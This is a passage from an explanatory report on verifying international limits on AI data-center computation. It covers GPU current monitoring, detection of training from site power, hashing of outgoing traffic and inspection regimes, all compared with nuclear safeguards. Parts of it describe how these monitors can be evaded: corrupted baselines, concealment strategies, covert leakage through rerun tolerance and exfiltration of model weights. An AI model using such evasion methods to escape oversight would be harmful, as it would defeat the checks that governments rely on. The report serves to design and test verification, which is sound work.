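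Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a study from November, tried to avoid that weakness by teaching the software only what declared work looks like. The method has four steps:

1. The operator declares what the accelerator will do. In the experiment, it could read prompts, generate text or sit idle.
2. The verifier records the current while the accelerator does only those things.
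3. Software learns the normal patterns, and the verifier uses separate recordings to set an alarm threshold.
4. During monitoring, the software flags any five-second window that looks too unusual. An alarm starts when it has flagged three of five consecutive windows.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The results were very good:

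| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows of prohibited training, including disguised training | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Windows of declared text generation | 0.6% flagged |
| Windows of declared idle time | 0.1% flagged |
| Training episodes hidden within declared work | All 188 detected, typically within 3 seconds |
| Continuous monitoring of declared work | One alarm in 8.8 hours |

The last figure may understate the false alarm rate for a busy chip. The accelerator was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour, so a busy chip could produce several false alarms an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours from each accelerator, inspectors at a site with 100,000 of them would get more than 11,000 alarms an hour. They would have to combine data from many chips or require much stronger evidence before investigating, and either could make a small hidden job harder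 to detect.

An alarm also means only that the work wasn't declared. The monitor raised alarms almost constantly when the accelerator ran ordinary non-AI programs that hadn't been declared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself prove a violation.

The method depends heavily on the recordings of normal work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97 percent of declared idle time. These false alarms are a nuisance, but the verifier can at least tell that something is wrong. When the recordings had a different fault, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. An operator could also corrupt the recordings deliberately.

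Rokkasho's trials with water and uranium gave inspectors a baseline free of theft, but accelerators have no harmless substitute for computation. The verifier would have to watch the baseline recordings closely and spread them over several days, because a baseline from a single session flagged 29 percent of normal text generation on other days. The verifier should also test the monitor occasionally by running known training. A working monitor flagged all of this training, while the silently failing one flagged 0.17 percent. A monitor that passes may still miss training that looks more like declared work.

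The experiment also leaves open whether the monitor would work on larger and more varied workloads. Frontier training uses thousands of accelerators at once, and a commercial site may run hundreds of different jobs, each of which the verifier would have to record. Kimpson didn't test the monitor against an operator who had studied it and adapted to it.

Putting a probe on every accelerator would be a big job, so it would help if a meter on the site's main supply could detect training. In large training runs, the accelerators alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The software needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged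 over no more than half a second.

In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a meter checked every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day. Runs using the most effective of eight concealment strategies escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, though, the software detected at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, the strategy raised the computation needed for training by 93 to 267 percent.

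The meter responds to a regular rhythm, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger it. It also can't show how much training took place. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, so their results come from a model of a data center.

### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Inspectors could also monitor the data leaving the site, since a hidden training run is of limited use if the operator can't get the model out or let anyone use it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would keep evidence of all this traffic without showing the traffic itself to the verifier.

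It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. If anyone changes a single character, the code comes out completely different, and nobody can work backward from the code to the data. The proposed system would work as follows:

1. All traffic between the accelerators and the outside world passes through the device.
2. The device standardizes the timing and technical labels of the traffic, because an operator could use them to carry hidden messages.
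3. It calculates hashes of the content and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives a copy through an optical splitter and can check that nothing else has gone out.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, an auditor picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same output.

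The operator commits to every record before it knows which ones the auditor will pick. Rokkasho's sampling system runs on fixed schedules, so its selections can't surprise the operator in this way.

Suppose the operator has falsified 0.1 percent of the records. Each random challenge then has a 99.9 percent chance of landing on an honest one. The chance that 3,200 challenges will find at least one false record is:

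1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 0.96

An auditor who makes 3,200 challenges has a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1 percent of records, however many records there are. If the operator falsified only 0.01 percent, that chance would fall to 27 percent, and the auditor would need about 32,000 challenges to bring it back to 96 percent.

When plutonium is measured, a small false declaration in every batch can be hidden by measurement error. With hashes, a slightly false record fails the check just as clearly as a completely false one, so the operator gains nothing by making each falsification small. The operator can still choose how many records to falsify, but the auditor can improve the odds of detection by checking more of them.

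That advantage depends on being able to rerun the work exactly. AI systems can give slightly different answers to the same request because of rounding in the hardware. If the auditor has to tolerate small differences, measurement error returns, and an operator could use the tolerance to send information out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 accelerators could in the worst case leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a large model in less than three days. Software that gives exactly repeatable answers already exists and could remove much of the need for this tolerance.

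A more basic limit is that the device records only what crosses the boundary. An operator could train a model inside the site and leave it there, and every outgoing record would still be genuine. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want additional taps on the connections between accelerators. They also assume that guards, cameras or other physical checks rule out any unmonitored connection, much as inspectors at Rokkasho had to rule out an undeclared pipe.

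The amount of data is large but manageable. In the worst-case estimate for 100,000 accelerators serving users, the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator would store 1,260 petabytes of original data. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a site. Grouping more data under each hash and storing the originals more efficiently could greatly reduce both amounts of data.

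### When the records disagree

Inspectors would learn most by comparing the operator's declarations with the power and network records. This resembles comparing the liquid leaving one tank at Rokkasho with the liquid reaching the next.

Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 accelerators answered users' questions from midnight to 6 a.m., a total of 60,000 chip-hours. Cankaya and colleagues assume that an accelerator can produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, the outgoing records should contain 432 billion tokens. If they contain only 389 billion, then about 6,000 chip-hours, or 10 percent of the declared work, are unexplained.

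A shortfall in output may have an innocent explanation, as often happens when 100 liters go missing between tanks. Some accelerators may have been idle because fewer users were awake. Users may have sent long documents, which take time to process but don't add to the output. Some equipment may have failed.

The power records can help separate these explanations, as density and mass measurements do for the tanks. If the accelerators were waiting, their current should match the idle pattern about a tenth of the time. If they were reading long documents, it should match the pattern for that work. If it matches neither, inspectors have good reason to ask questions.

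The comparison is less direct than the one between tanks, where inspectors measure the same liquid twice. In a data center, inspectors would have to convert tokens and electrical patterns into chip-hours, and the conversion rates change with the model, the hardware and the length of the questions, so a mismatch of a few percent might not indicate a problem.

A missing chip-hour can't be found later, as liquid left in a pipe can. But an auditor can rerun a stored request after a year, by which time a batch of plutonium solution would have moved on through the plant.

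If a discrepancy remains, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious area more closely, and in extreme cases demand that the operator switch off some or all of its accelerators. A shutdown would stop any hidden work in progress. But it wouldn't let inspectors take stock of past computation, as a shutdown at Rokkasho lets them take stock of plutonium.

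### What exists so far

Most of these methods are at an early stage:

| Method | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| Tracing accelerators | Epoch AI traced most frontier chips to their owners, but tracking every new chip is still a proposal |
| Recognizing work from an accelerator's current | Gargiulo and Kulp, and later Kimpson, tested it on a single H200 |
| Limiting hidden computation by total energy | Kimpson and colleagues measured it on A100s, with no version for a whole site |
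| Detecting training from a site's power | Kimpson and colleagues simulated it |
| Hashing traffic at the boundary | Cankaya and colleagues designed the device and simulated part of it in software |
| Closing a full compute balance | Baker and colleagues described how it might work |

The hashing device is probably closer to being built than its place in the table suggests. The software simulation handled only about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of what a site with 100,000 accelerators might send out. But companies already sell most of the parts, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar network taps to record trading. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, starting with one AI server and one server to check its work.

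## Applying Rokkasho's design choices to an AI data center

Most of the equipment for monitoring AI data centers is still being designed, so its developers can learn from Rokkasho's mistakes. But Japan had accepted inspection before JNFL designed the plant, and it shared the work with the IAEA. The United States and China are rivals, and either might use inspections to steal from the other. This difference affects nearly every design choice.

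### Drawings and construction checks

The IAEA saw Rokkasho's drawings early but had no list of requirements ready, so the design hardly changed. For a data center, the list could be fairly short. Inspectors would want a room for their computers, space on the main cables for power meters, and as few outside network connections as possible. These features cost little if they are planned before construction.

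Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's design checks to make sure nobody builds a data center with hidden rooms for undeclared accelerators. A fairly small room could hold a thousand accelerators, which could exceed the EU's training threshold if they ran for a year. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 Nvidia H100s with about 10 megawatts, so the room would draw roughly 1 megawatt. Inspectors could trace the power cables and the cooling pipes needed to remove that much heat, rather than search for the room itself.

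Inspectors would have much less time during construction than they had at Rokkasho, where they formally verified the main plant about every six weeks for years. At that pace, a data center that took 18 months to build would get 13 verifications. That might be enough, since a hall full of racks is simpler than a cell full of pipes, and inspectors could return after the data center opened.

The bigger problem is that the contents keep changing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald 2026) cites a study of 1,056 accelerators in which about 0.45 percent a year had to be physically replaced. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year, or more than one a day.

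Upgrades would add many more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a new chip feature would take about four years to become widespread enough for monitoring. If a site replaced all 100,000 accelerators over four years, workers would swap about 70 a day. Rokkasho's laser scanner could show that a pipe had moved, but it couldn't distinguish a new server from an identical-looking old one, so inspectors would have to check serial numbers and keep their records up to date for as long as the site operated.

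A cheater could also avoid design checks by putting the chips in another building. Baker and colleagues therefore class these checks as only a supplement to other methods. The 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If they can, a cheater would not need to risk hiding a room at an inspected site. Construction checks are still worth doing, because power and network measurements would miss anything carried by cables the inspectors don't know about.

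### A forum before a treaty

The LASCAR forum gave the IAEA useful advice, but it started too late to have much influence on Rokkasho's design. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) proposes that rival countries test monitoring equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty. Participants in the joint tests would include government agencies, AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers, security specialists and independent scientists. They could start with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

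Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a research initiative within an existing organization, such as the OECD's Global Partnership for AI. This would save time, but Krawec also wants the initiative to promote collaboration between the United States and China, and China isn't a member of the OECD.

A LASCAR for data centers would need different things from each group:

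- Operators would have to provide power and network recordings from working sites. Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate theirs.
- Chipmakers would have to disclose how efficiently their chips run different kinds of work, and what security flaws they know about. Otherwise, inspectors might not be able to tell a slow, honest training run from a fast one with hidden work alongside it.
- Rival states would have to agree on which kinds of cheating to test for, and let each other's specialists try to defeat the equipment.

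States may be reluctant to do this because their specialists would be teaching a rival how to cheat. Daley proposes a panel that both sides trust, which would keep the most sensitive methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty.

Even a good forum couldn't decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

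A forum would also have to work quickly. LASCAR took less than four years, but AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an inspection proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that Uppsala University published in June 2026. A forum that took four years to report might describe equipment for data centers that no longer existed.

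In November 2026, Chinese, American and other specialists jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which considers how China and the United States could conduct verification research that both would trust. They write that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with governments and industry.

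### Instruments that rivals could trust

After Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson advised the IAEA, the state and the operator to have their own instruments wherever possible. Separate instruments are harder to arrange between rivals. An American company would not want a sealed Chinese instrument beside its accelerators, because it might spy on them or be able to shut them down. If the company supplied the instrument instead, Chinese inspectors couldn't trust its readings.

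Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides vet:

1. Both sides use the same design, keep it as simple as possible and publish it.
2. The host watches the devices being made, scans them and takes a random sample apart.
3. The host physically limits what the devices can transmit.
4. The inspectors use tamper-evident enclosures and regularly examine a random sample of them.

Dismantling a random sample of devices works best against widespread cheating. Suppose inspectors install 1,000 devices and the host dismantles 50 at random. If 50 of the 1,000 contain a hidden transmitter, the host has a better than 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 5 percent.

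Limiting how fast a network device can send data protects against a leak through that single device. Suppose the weights of a large model, the numbers it learned in training, take up a terabyte. A device limited to a kilobyte a second would need about 32 years to leak them. But 1,000 such devices working together would need only about 12 days, so the host would also have to limit the whole site's output.

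These precautions matter more at an AI data center than they did at Rokkasho, because a spy who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. Copying every reading from Rokkasho would reveal a lot about the plant but wouldn't give the spy any plutonium. The data center would also hold the questions and documents of millions of users, who never agreed to an inspection.

Daley mainly objects that even innocuous readings can reveal secrets. A rival could use records of power use and outages to estimate how often a company runs experiments, how reliable its chips are, or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. It could also store the data and analyze them again later with better AI. If the host responds by releasing less data, the inspectors become less certain and ask for more access, which makes the host even more worried about spying.

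To slow this cycle, Daley would let the host check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. No one knows whether this could work against a determined government. Rokkasho's jointly sealed cabinets did something similar for paper drawings, although an inspector could still remember what the drawings showed.

Inspectors could also use security features inside the accelerators, much as they use signals from JNFL's own sensors at Rokkasho. Baker and colleagues say this would give the clearest view of what the chips were doing, but that such features have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies.

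Separate devices could also be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues think designing, building and deploying them might take as little as several months of focused work. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Ansari also argues that monitoring hardware doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA applies the same standard to its seals and enclosures.

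### A cluster in place of a laboratory

Rokkasho's inspectors needed a laboratory at the plant because shipping samples to Austria was too slow. For an AI data center, secrecy is a better reason than speed to put a verification cluster on site. The host may not want its model weights to leave the building, and data travel much faster than physical samples.

Baker and colleagues divide control of such a cluster between the inspectors and the host. The inspectors supply, guard and run the computers. The host controls the space around them, searches people as they leave, and blocks radio signals and unapproved wires. The host can send large amounts of data in, but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail," comes out.

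The cluster would repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run and compare the results with the host's hashed records. A small cluster could check a large site this way. If 10,000 accelerators spent 10 seconds on one of these parts, 100 similar ones would need at least 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to repeat it.

Unlike the analysts at Rokkasho, who can see what they are measuring, inspectors at an AI data center wouldn't see the data. Baker and colleagues consider three ways to run the tests. Fixed software is the simplest but can't follow up on a strange result. Human auditors can, but they may learn secrets. AI auditors could investigate and then have their memory erased, but both sides would have to trust them.

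Harack and colleagues propose putting the verification computers in a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and secure together. This would avoid one weakness of Rokkasho, where the inspectors' laboratory is in JNFL's building. But a neutral center would hold several countries' most valuable secrets in one place, so a single break-in could be disastrous. The parties would also have to agree on where to put it and what would happen to it if one of them left the agreement.

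Repeating work doesn't prove that the host did it. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might be able to fabricate records of a run that never took place, so inspectors would need extra tests to catch forgeries. The cluster might also need the same type of chip the host uses, and a chip from a rival's supplier could contain a hidden function that produces false results. Inspectors could guard against this by having the host adapt the work to run on chips from a supplier the inspectors trust.

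### How many inspectors

Even with its unattended systems, Rokkasho still needed inspectors at the plant around the clock. Most designs for AI agreements include inspectors too. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven call for on-site inspectors, five for tamper-proof cameras, and three for rerunning declared work.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying mainly on continuous remote monitoring. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and would visit other sites if the data looked suspicious or a member state asked. The proposal draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other directly.

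They would also let certain anomalies trigger an inspection automatically, because governments often hesitate to accuse a country with powerful friends. With current methods, this could keep inspectors very busy. Each site-level power meter alone would produce about three false alarms a day.

People on site can also check that the equipment is real. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. They recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, inspectors watching remotely could ask staff to do something unexpected.

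Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes five to six people if each works 200 eight-hour shifts a year. The number of inspectors worldwide would depend mostly on how many sites there were. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were all in equally large data centers, the figures would be:

| Chips per site | Sites | Inspectors needed | Inspector pay as a share of chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
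| 100,000 | about 200 | about 1,100 | about 0.1% a year |
| 10,000 | about 2,000 | about 11,000 | about 1% a year |

For comparison, the IAEA had about 250 inspectors in 2009. The last column assumes that each inspector earns $500,000 and each chip costs $30,000.

That salary is far above the $80,000 to $130,000 that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for international inspectors. But they say senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and an inspectorate would compete for some of these engineers. A large site could easily afford 1,100 inspectors, but recruiting that many might be difficult.

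Permanent inspectors therefore make sense only at the largest sites. The large data centers that Epoch AI has identified hold about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the world total. Inspectors would have to cover most of the rest with remote monitoring and random visits.

A rough calculation in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that direct inspection costs, including disruption, would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation. The calculation assumes that chips would have built-in verification features, which would reduce inspectors' work.

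### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Krawec looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three in detail, without taking a position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI." She rates a database of public information as highly feasible, voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible, and mandatory hardware inventories as the least feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them. That would make Rokkasho's approach hard to copy, since all of its accounting starts from a mandatory inventory.

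Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose creating a new organization for this work instead of giving it to the IAEA. They would model the organization partly on the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, especially in how it works with industry.

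Skeptics doubt that inspectors would have anything comparable to plutonium to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but there is nothing equivalent to count or measure for AI capabilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that independent experts can validate the physical measurements used in arms control but have no comparable way to detect harmful AI behavior before it happens.

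This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what AI models can do. It is weaker against a treaty that limits computation at large sites, because inspectors can count accelerators and measure power. But computation may become a less reliable measure of danger as algorithms improve. Daley adds that models can gain abilities without new training by using more computation to answer a question. The parties would have to keep revising the limit, and each revision could reopen the political argument.

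*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that international agreements are hard to enforce when relations are tense, that AI develops faster than diplomacy, and that companies may gain too much influence over the institution meant to oversee them. As with LASCAR, that influence can arise even when everyone has good reasons to cooperate.

Baker would start with a limited system that governments could strengthen later. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, including in Iraq, until governments gave inspectors more information and access. No major violation is known to have escaped the strengthened inspections. However, Iraq nearly built a bomb before governments agreed to the changes, and governments might not get a similar chance to strengthen an AI agreement.

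### What existing agreements allow

As of early December 2026, no public agreement appears to let foreign inspectors monitor what AI data centers compute. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

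Trump and the heads of leading AI companies also agreed in September on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That agreement is between a government and companies, so it gives other countries no right to inspect.

The closest existing practice is probably the on-site inspection of exported American chips. Inspectors check that the chips are still where the buyer said they would be, but not what the chips are computing. These inspections enforce American export law and give other countries no right to inspect data centers in the United States.
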